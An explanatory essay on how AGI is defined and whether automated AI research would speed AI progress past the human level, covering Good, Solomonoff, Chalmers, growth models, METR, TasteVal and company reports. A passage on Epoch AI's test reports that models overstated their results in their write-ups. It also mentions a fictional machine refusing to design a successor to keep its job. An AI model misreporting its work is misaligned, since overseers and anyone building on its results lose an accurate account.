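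The machine in an earlier version of the argument could be less capable. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1959 report in which Good expected an "explosion" as soon as people had a machine "good enough" to work on designing an even better one. Such a machine would not have to surpass anyone at other tasks, such as poetry or diplomacy.

### What a self-improving program needs

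In 1966 Marvin Minsky wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. The programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reproduces the passage.

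Recognising an improvement is sometimes easy. A program that changes how it searches for chess moves can play a hundred games against its old version and count the wins. Judging an improvement is much harder when the result is hard to score, as with a change meant to make a program's advice wiser. Neither of Minsky's conditions refers to human-level ability.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made self-improvement one of a series of milestones. He labelled them A to G, and A was the Dartmouth meeting itself. The others lay in the future:

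- **B:** a general theory of problem solving
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read
- **E:** a machine with a problem-solving ability near that of a human, in the fields its builders designed it for
- **F:** a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity

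Solomonoff put milestone C, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, before human-level ability, but nobody had reached that milestone when he wrote. Newell and Simon had failed to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. A later program, Eurisko, had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

The human standard for milestones F and G is a community, which avoids the problem of teams in Good's definition. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing, and he wanted to know what would happen when machines joined them. Let *c* be the size of the community, counting both people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

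d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, the community grows faster when yearly spending on machines, *R*, is higher or when a dollar buys more computing power. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would double *x* every four years, so one twice as large would double it every two. He scaled *R* so that a year of spending at *R* = 1 would buy, at the starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community. With *R* at only 0.1, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years.

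Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before then, but he still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a faster machine isn't necessarily more intelligent. The crucial assumption is that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress. Solomonoff suspected that machines would do even better, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas much faster than two scientists can by talking. But researchers also duplicate each other's work and wait for factories and experiments, and adding researchers would not shorten the wait.

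Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, later used the term "seed AI" for a system designed to understand and modify itself. He did not offer it as a shortcut to general intelligence, because a program with very little understanding could only tidy up its own code, and people would have to do nearly all the improving at first. He contrasted this process with the growth of human knowledge. People know far more than they did 10,000 years ago, but their brains have hardly changed, whereas a seed AI that improves itself may also get better at finding the next improvement. Whether it then keeps improving depends on whether each improvement makes enough new ones possible.

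### Chalmers's version

Chalmers turned Good's few lines into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", meaning unless something like a war or a ban gets in the way.

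Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that whoever builds a machine as intelligent as an average human will probably be able to extend the method they used. If they used machine learning, for example, they could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise therefore does not require the machine to do AI research, which an average human can't do and the machine may not be able to do either. Chalmers accepts that some methods can't be extended this way. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them.

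The third premise, in which the machines do the research, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%.

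Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection about what is possible. He replies that small differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design, and compares Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. But Turing also had years of training and other mathematicians' work to build on, which weakens the comparison. Chalmers has a better reply to the objection that people may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence. He says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently.

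Another objection is that an explosion in one ability might not improve others. A machine might keep getting better at programming without getting better at making peace. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires an ability *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create a system with more still. It also requires some ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. For example, *G* could be programming and *H* could be some kind of scientific reasoning.

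*H* does not even have to rise in the same machine. For example, skill at design might help a machine build happy machines, even though it probably wouldn't make the designer happy. This version of the argument doesn't require any system to match people at everything, and Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start with a system far below the human level in overall intelligence.

He thinks that if there is no explosion, the most likely reason is that people or machines will not want one. Good had considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

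### A fifth task

These arguments make the choice of human standard more important. In the earlier four-task example, an AI system beat typical adults at every task but beat median practitioners only at summarising and diagnosis. Suppose the researchers add a fifth task, designing a better learning algorithm. Typical adults score 0 out of 100, median practitioners score 50, and the system scores 20.

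A system that scores 0 on AI research still passes when compared with typical adults, who also score 0, but it fails against practitioners. The phrase "matches humans on every cognitive task, including AI research" could therefore describe a system that contributes nothing to the field or one that could staff a laboratory, depending on which humans the author means.

The difference between median and top researchers also matters. An accounting firm can do well with median accountants, but in research one very good idea can be worth more than years of ordinary ones, and everyone in the company can use it. This may be why the AI Futures Project compares its research systems with top researchers.

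Limits on cost and number of attempts also become more important. A score of 20 means that one attempt in five succeeds. If a laboratory can compare algorithms cheaply, it can let the system try ten times and keep the best result, which gives an 89% chance of at least one success. A practitioner who tries once succeeds only half the time. The 89% figure assumes that the attempts fail independently, but AI systems often repeat the same mistake. Testing an algorithm can also cost far more than devising it. Even so, a system could be very useful for AI research before its success rate per attempt matched a practitioner's.

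### Why AGI might not stay at the human level

If a definition of AGI includes AI research, and good researchers set the standard, a system that qualifies can do the work those researchers would have done next. Without that requirement, a system can qualify and still depend on people to build a better one.

An AI system could add to a company's research capacity without being better than the people who built it. A company with 500 researchers could triple its number of researchers by running a thousand copies of a system equal to its median researcher, if it had enough computers.

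Yudkowsky argued that it would be a strange coincidence if machines stopped improving at the human level. People are just the first species intelligent enough to study the question, so their level is not special in evolution. This is a good argument against a permanent stop, but it doesn't show how long the next step would take.

AGI in this sense is a stage that more capable AI could follow, so we could predict when it will arrive and still know little about what AI will be like a few years later. The next stage might not come, because a company could forbid the system to work on AI or run out of chips for experiments. The definition also doesn't settle whether progress would speed up.

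### Testing a system by the pace of research

Most definitions of AGI need a list of tasks to test. Including AI research makes another kind of test possible, because a system that is good at AI research should make AI improve faster. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure this speedup with the "AI R&D progress multiplier". It compares two copies of a leading AI company with the same computing power, one of which may not use any AI from after 2024 to improve its algorithms. If the restricted copy needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

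Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a multiplier of about 5 from a "superhuman coder", a system that can write and run the code for experiments as well as a company's best programmer, but much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. They thought it would make coding about 100 times as fast but would do little to speed up other work, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next.

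Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project. Making coding 100 times as fast would cut the project's total time to 50.5%, so the project would go only about twice as fast. For the project to go five times as fast, coding would have to take up about 81% of the original time. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at a fivefold speedup partly because they expect companies to change their priorities once coding takes much less time.

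With this test, nobody has to agree on a set of tasks or on whose performance to use as the standard. But somebody has to estimate how fast the company's research would have gone without AI. A high multiplier also does not show that a system matches people. An AI tool that found every bug in a program within seconds might double the pace of research and still be unable to do any researcher's job.

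Sarma and colleagues regard the acceleration of AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems automate more than 50% of AI research. This threshold again depends on how the work is counted, since half the tasks in a laboratory may not take up half the hours. AI companies are in the best position to measure automation, but Sarma and colleagues think the companies may be reluctant to share the results because of competitors and regulators.

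### Definitions based on research alone

If research is the task with the largest consequences, a definition could leave out most of the others. Holden Karnofsky proposed such a definition in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). His term "PASTA", short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, means AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid some of the "unnecessary baggage" in debates about AGI, and he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to transform the world.

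PASTA can be a single system or a collection. Karnofsky imagines some AI systems writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" systems assigning the work. None of them would need to be very general, just as 22 separate programs could pass Nilsson's employment test.

Karnofsky expects large effects because of a feedback loop. More PASTA systems would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more and better systems. Computers already contribute to innovation, but innovation still depends on people, whose number grows slowly. He thinks it would be enough for the systems to be as good as people at making more of themselves, so the loop would not need an intelligence explosion.

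PASTA covers all of science and technology, not just AI research, so a system that could design better AI but not a new battery would not qualify. The definition also does not specify how large the speed-up must be, so a 5% increase in the rate of progress might count.

The "superhuman AI researcher" is a narrower standard than AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it in April 2025 as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project kept the name but dropped the requirements for speed and number of copies. The system now has to be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a company whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one, using only 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to do all the company's coding with 5%. Forecasts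 made before the change are therefore about a much faster system than those made after it.

Neither version requires the system to do anything except AI research. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone, TED-AI, for matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

### Does AI research require every other human ability?

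Much of AI research is computer work with results that are easy to check. A researcher can change a training program, run it, and see whether the new model makes fewer mistakes, without waiting for cells or crops to grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into selecting experiments and implementing them, and they expect AI to automate implementation first. Developers can train a system on the large amount of code people have already written, and can create more practice material because it is relatively easy to tell whether code works.

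Researchers also do not need every ability they give their models. Someone can improve a model's poetry without being a poet. The work doesn't require singing in tune or calming an angry customer, so a machine might do AI research well while failing at tasks that typical adults find easy.

Selecting experiments is harder to automate. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste", which also includes setting a direction and learning from the results. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to spend a year improving its chatbot's memory. To judge this well, a researcher needs to know what people would use the memory for, whether a cheaper workaround would do, and why earlier attempts failed. Nobody can check her answer by running a test overnight, and if the project succeeds, nobody will know what a different project would have achieved.

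Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that correct answers for training this kind of judgement are hard to find. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack skills its training had not taught, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would take a scientific advance, perhaps because research requires learning from less data than coding does. These figures are rough guesses, but they imply that superhuman coding ability probably would not bring superhuman research ability with it.

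The argument for early automation is much stronger for engineering than for AI research as a whole. A system that just implements other people's experiments does only part of a researcher's job, however fast it works.

A machine that could do all the work of AI research would probably have to learn from few examples, remember months of failed experiments and plan the next ones. These abilities are useful almost everywhere. The machine might not know how to moderate an online forum or contest a parking fine, but it could probably learn. If so, AI research requires most of the abilities included in definitions based on learning, but relatively few of the specific skills on any list of tasks.

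Even if a research machine could not learn some task itself, it might build another machine that could. This possibility greatly shortens Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. They estimated how long people without AI help would need to get from a system vastly better than the best AI researchers to one vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Yet their median dates for the two systems are only five months apart, because they expected the first system to do the research. The wide range shows that they were very unsure how long people would need, but they clearly did not think that being good at AI research was the same as being good at everything.

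### Does matching humans at everything else bring AI research?

Whether a system that matches humans at every other task could also do AI research depends mostly on which humans it is compared with. A system that matched typical adults at every other task might be no use at AI research, since typical adults can't do it either.

A system that matched the best experts in every other field would probably be able to improve learning algorithms too, because AI research draws on programming, statistics, mathematics and experimental design. It might not be good at AI research immediately, just as a physicist who moves into AI usually needs time to learn which ideas are worth trying. But it would have most of the necessary skills, so excluding AI research from the definition would make little difference.

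If AGI means being able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, it includes the ability to learn AI research, because some people have learned it. A system could meet that definition before it had learned anything about the subject, and would then need the equivalent of several years' study to do AI research. It also matters which people the system is compared with. Most adults would not become good AI researchers however long they studied, and a system that learned only as well as they do might not either.

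## Does automated AI research carry a system quickly past the human level?

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves out how hard the next improvement is to find. Better AI systems can add to the research effort, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and economists can compare the two using a standard model of growth through new ideas.

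### A model of research that feeds itself

Let *A* be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much useful work the company gets from a given set of chips. Let *R* be its research effort. In the model,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
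- β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β and λ are both 1, a company has to double its effort every time *A* doubles just to keep the same growth rate.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire them. If AI systems do all of it, *R* can grow with *A*, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

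The table shows how many months each doubling of *A* takes when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With β = 0.5 that is about 1.41, so the second doubling takes 12 ÷ 1.41 = 8.5 months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software must have some maximum efficiency on a given set of chips, so the equation has to fail before then. Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, therefore include such a limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

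With β = 1.5, progress keeps slowing, but the software still becomes eight times as good in 53 months. A system that began as the equal of a good researcher would probably be well past that level by then. Passing the human level therefore doesn't require *r* to exceed 1, as an explosion does. How quickly it happens also depends on the first doubling, which could take much less than 12 months if a company suddenly had a hundred thousand AI researchers.

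### Estimates of *r*

When λ = 1, *r* is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Researchers can estimate *r* from a field's history if they know how much effort went in and how much the software improved. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024) at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their estimate was above 1 for image recognition and below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

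Eth and Davidson (2025) rely heavily on those figures in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even if a company got no more chips. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They think an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, but would be unlikely to compress ten years of progress into one.

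A value of 1.2 is only just explosive. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so the software has to become 64 times as good before progress is twice as fast. At 3.6, each doubling takes about 39% less time, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. The range therefore covers both a rapid explosion and a near standstill.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the uncertainty much. Companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so the record does not clearly show what the extra researchers would have achieved without the extra chips. It also describes human researchers, who may duplicate each other's work more or less than copies of one AI system would. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test the assumptions behind models like this as rigorously as scientists test climate models.

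### Experiments need computing power

The most important objection to the model is that adding automated researchers is not enough to speed up progress, because they also need chips. Much of AI research consists of training models to see what happens, and a company does not get more chips by improving its software. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but only the same chips as before, they might wait a long time to run their experiments.

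The size of the problem depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises effective research effort by only 41%, so that *R* grows with the square root of *A*. In the first row of the table, the growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(0.5 − 0.5), which is constant. Every doubling takes 12 months, so growth is steady rather than explosive. If extra researchers were useless without extra chips, progress would slow down.

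Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a company needs half as much computing to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so both researchers and experiments grow with *A* and the original condition applies again. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if an idea has to be tested on the largest model the company can train, since that model will always take up most of the chips.

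Eth and Davidson also consider how long it takes to train a new system from scratch, which is currently months. In the first row of the table, the fourth doubling takes 4.2 months, so later ones might be shorter than a training run. They think there are ways around this too. For example, a company could use some of its efficiency gains to train a model of the same quality faster, but that would leave less for improving the model.

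Another reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Someone who can tell in advance which nine of ten ideas will fail needs a tenth of the chips. If AI systems became much better than people at this, they could make rapid progress with the hardware they had. Researchers have recently begun to measure how good AI systems are at it.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence on AI research ability concerns the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI systems and records how long the people take. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

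Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, such as making a program run faster.

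The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences in how fast people work would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

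Long tasks are a particular problem because few people have time to do them for a test. In METR's January 2026 update to its earlier task set, 31 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Some doublings in task length are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line on METR's chart assumes that the relationship between length and difficulty will not change like this again for longer tasks.

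Time horizons are good evidence about engineering but weaker evidence about full automation, because someone other than the model has chosen the task and defined success. METR's November tests therefore included some tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's own job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these failures may not last.

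A horizon measured on tidy tasks can also be much longer than one measured on a company's real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. The trend implied 80% horizons (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

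Naam's comparison has some weaknesses. He derived the METR side from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from direct tests of those models. Requests inside a company can also be vague or impossible, and a skilled employee would fail at some of them. But a machine that did all of a company's research would have to cope with vague requests, so the internal figures are more relevant here.

### How well do models choose experiments?

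*Takeoff Forecast* divided AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out, and expected choosing them to be harder to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested only the ability to choose experiments. The model being tested plays a researcher who cannot write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every test, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next.

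The eight tasks include choosing the data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt is limited to one high-end chip, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They paid the experts to read up on the field first, then gave them the same chip, time limits and AI assistant to write the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard.

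The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert reaches it after 20 hours and the model after 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

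This bears on the objection about chips, because a laboratory whose researchers have a multiplier of 2.3 makes progress 2.3 times as fast as it otherwise would. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 51% chance that improvements in choosing experiments could keep progress accelerating by themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model, the chance rose to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that a trend measured on single chips also holds for a company's largest experiments.

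Their other measure, the quality of a model's final result regardless of how much computing it used, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of a recent acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because the last improvements in a project take most of the time. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to her final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the last 5%. A model that works for 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25 if it gets 95% of the way and 1 if it matches her final score, so a small improvement in the result quadruples the multiplier.

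Models also made some mistakes that the experts avoided. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed a component. None of them, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component that was new to the field. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods is probably the best strategy for anyone, so the test does not show whether a model would invent something if it had to.

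Each task also comes with a fast and accurate score, while a researcher at a company often has to work out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with could still see their scores. Even so, a drop would be unsurprising, since a model that has to guess the goal will sometimes guess wrong.

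TasteVal's main limitation is that it supplies the problem, so it does not test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It uses 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had fairly strong opinions. The paper estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

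*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better, so a model with better judgement than theirs would score lower for disagreeing with them. But Fable 5 scored 60%, more likely because its judgement was worse than the researchers' than because it was better. Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the gap between models and researchers may already be smaller.

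### Inventing a method and answering an open question

In two other tests in 2026, AI systems had to do more of the research themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 53 and Claude Fable 5 would have reached 50.4.

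This tests invention better than TasteVal does, because combining known methods was not enough. It is also a severe test, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same problem and budget would probably not have found it. A system could fail this test and still be as good as the median researcher, but to match the best researchers it would sometimes have to make discoveries like this one.

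Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A human supervisor can catch an exaggerated result, but a fully automated laboratory would build on it unless other AI systems reliably detected the problem.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores give little evidence about whether they could have invented it. Any test of this kind is useful only briefly, because a good new method soon appears in papers and then in training data.

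Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using two questions from research not yet published. AI agents did all the engineering. The researchers from the original projects then judged both results and rejected them.

Two projects are a small sample, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail both in one case out of four. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been hard to persuade that another approach was as good. Still, the agents did not fail because of their engineering, which fits the other evidence that models do best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found the same pattern when it studied whether AI progress has accelerated. The three measures that showed an acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by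 rewarding correct answers automatically.

### What the companies' own records show

Tests use small, self-contained problems, but AI companies can observe real research, including the arguments about what to do next. They still have to estimate how fast that research would have gone without AI.

Some of the available evidence is weak. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the answer options were crude, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

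Counts of activity are more objective but can mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts, because research has many other bottlenecks, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

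Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the extreme case in which coding cannot replace any other part of the work. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, even writing code instantly could at most double useful output. A company that produced eight times as much code would therefore have wasted most of it, or used it to test ideas that were not worth testing before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

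The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for a speed-up of between 1.5 and 2 times.

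METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is important evidence for the view that *r* exceeds 1, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only if one includes unreleased models. Public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

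Even a confirmed doubling of speed would not show whether *r* is above or below 1, because replacing slow work with fast work gives a single boost in either case. Telling the two cases apart would require watching several improvements in a row, with roughly the same number of chips, to see whether each came sooner than the last. Companies keep buying more chips, so they are not running that experiment.

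By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

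The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

He may have been talking about newer models, or speaking more loosely than the October report. But both statements could also be true of the same period. In the growth model, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so research effort has to rise to keep progress steady. AI could have supplied much of that extra effort. It would then be a major factor in the gains, because they would have been smaller without it, even though the lab was moving no faster than before.

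The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real as well, since the two companies use different models and may have automated different amounts of their work. Each company also has its own index of ability, so "twice as fast" on one index might not be twice as fast on the other.

Neither company has reached the point the growth model describes, where AI systems do all the research and *R* grows with *A*. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes in October still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. While that is true, the company cannot double its research effort just by running twice as many AI systems, because it would also need more people to supervise them, or each person would have to supervise more systems.

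## How much do expert forecasts depend on the wording?

The public usually hears AGI forecasts as a single year, without the definition behind it. Giving different definitions to similar groups of experts is a good way to find out how much the definition matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, although they mainly wanted to know what AI researchers expected.

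"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of the 18,459 people emailed, 2,778 (15%) replied. They were offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Researchers in industry were less likely to reply than others.

Grace and colleagues divided the respondents at random. One group of 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

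Both groups had to ignore any advantage people have just for being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Neither definition excludes physical work, so both cover more than cognitive tasks. The main difference under the schema is that one definition's task set consists of tasks and the other's of whole jobs.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They compared the results with two earlier surveys that used the same definitions. The first was the 2016 survey of 352 researchers that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

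| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The newest of these forecasts date from 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and many of the respondents have probably changed their minds since. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, still listed no results from it on its blog in January 2026. The gap between the two definitions has probably changed less than the forecast dates, since it appeared in all three surveys.

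### Why the gap is odd

Jobs are made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do each part of a solicitor's job, from reading contracts to calming clients. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but in 2023 the respondents put it 69 years later. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so it is very unlikely that one group contained more sceptics by chance.

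Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could explain part of the gap. Without that assumption, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a ruinous war has to lower all her probabilities by a fifth, which makes her 50% date later.

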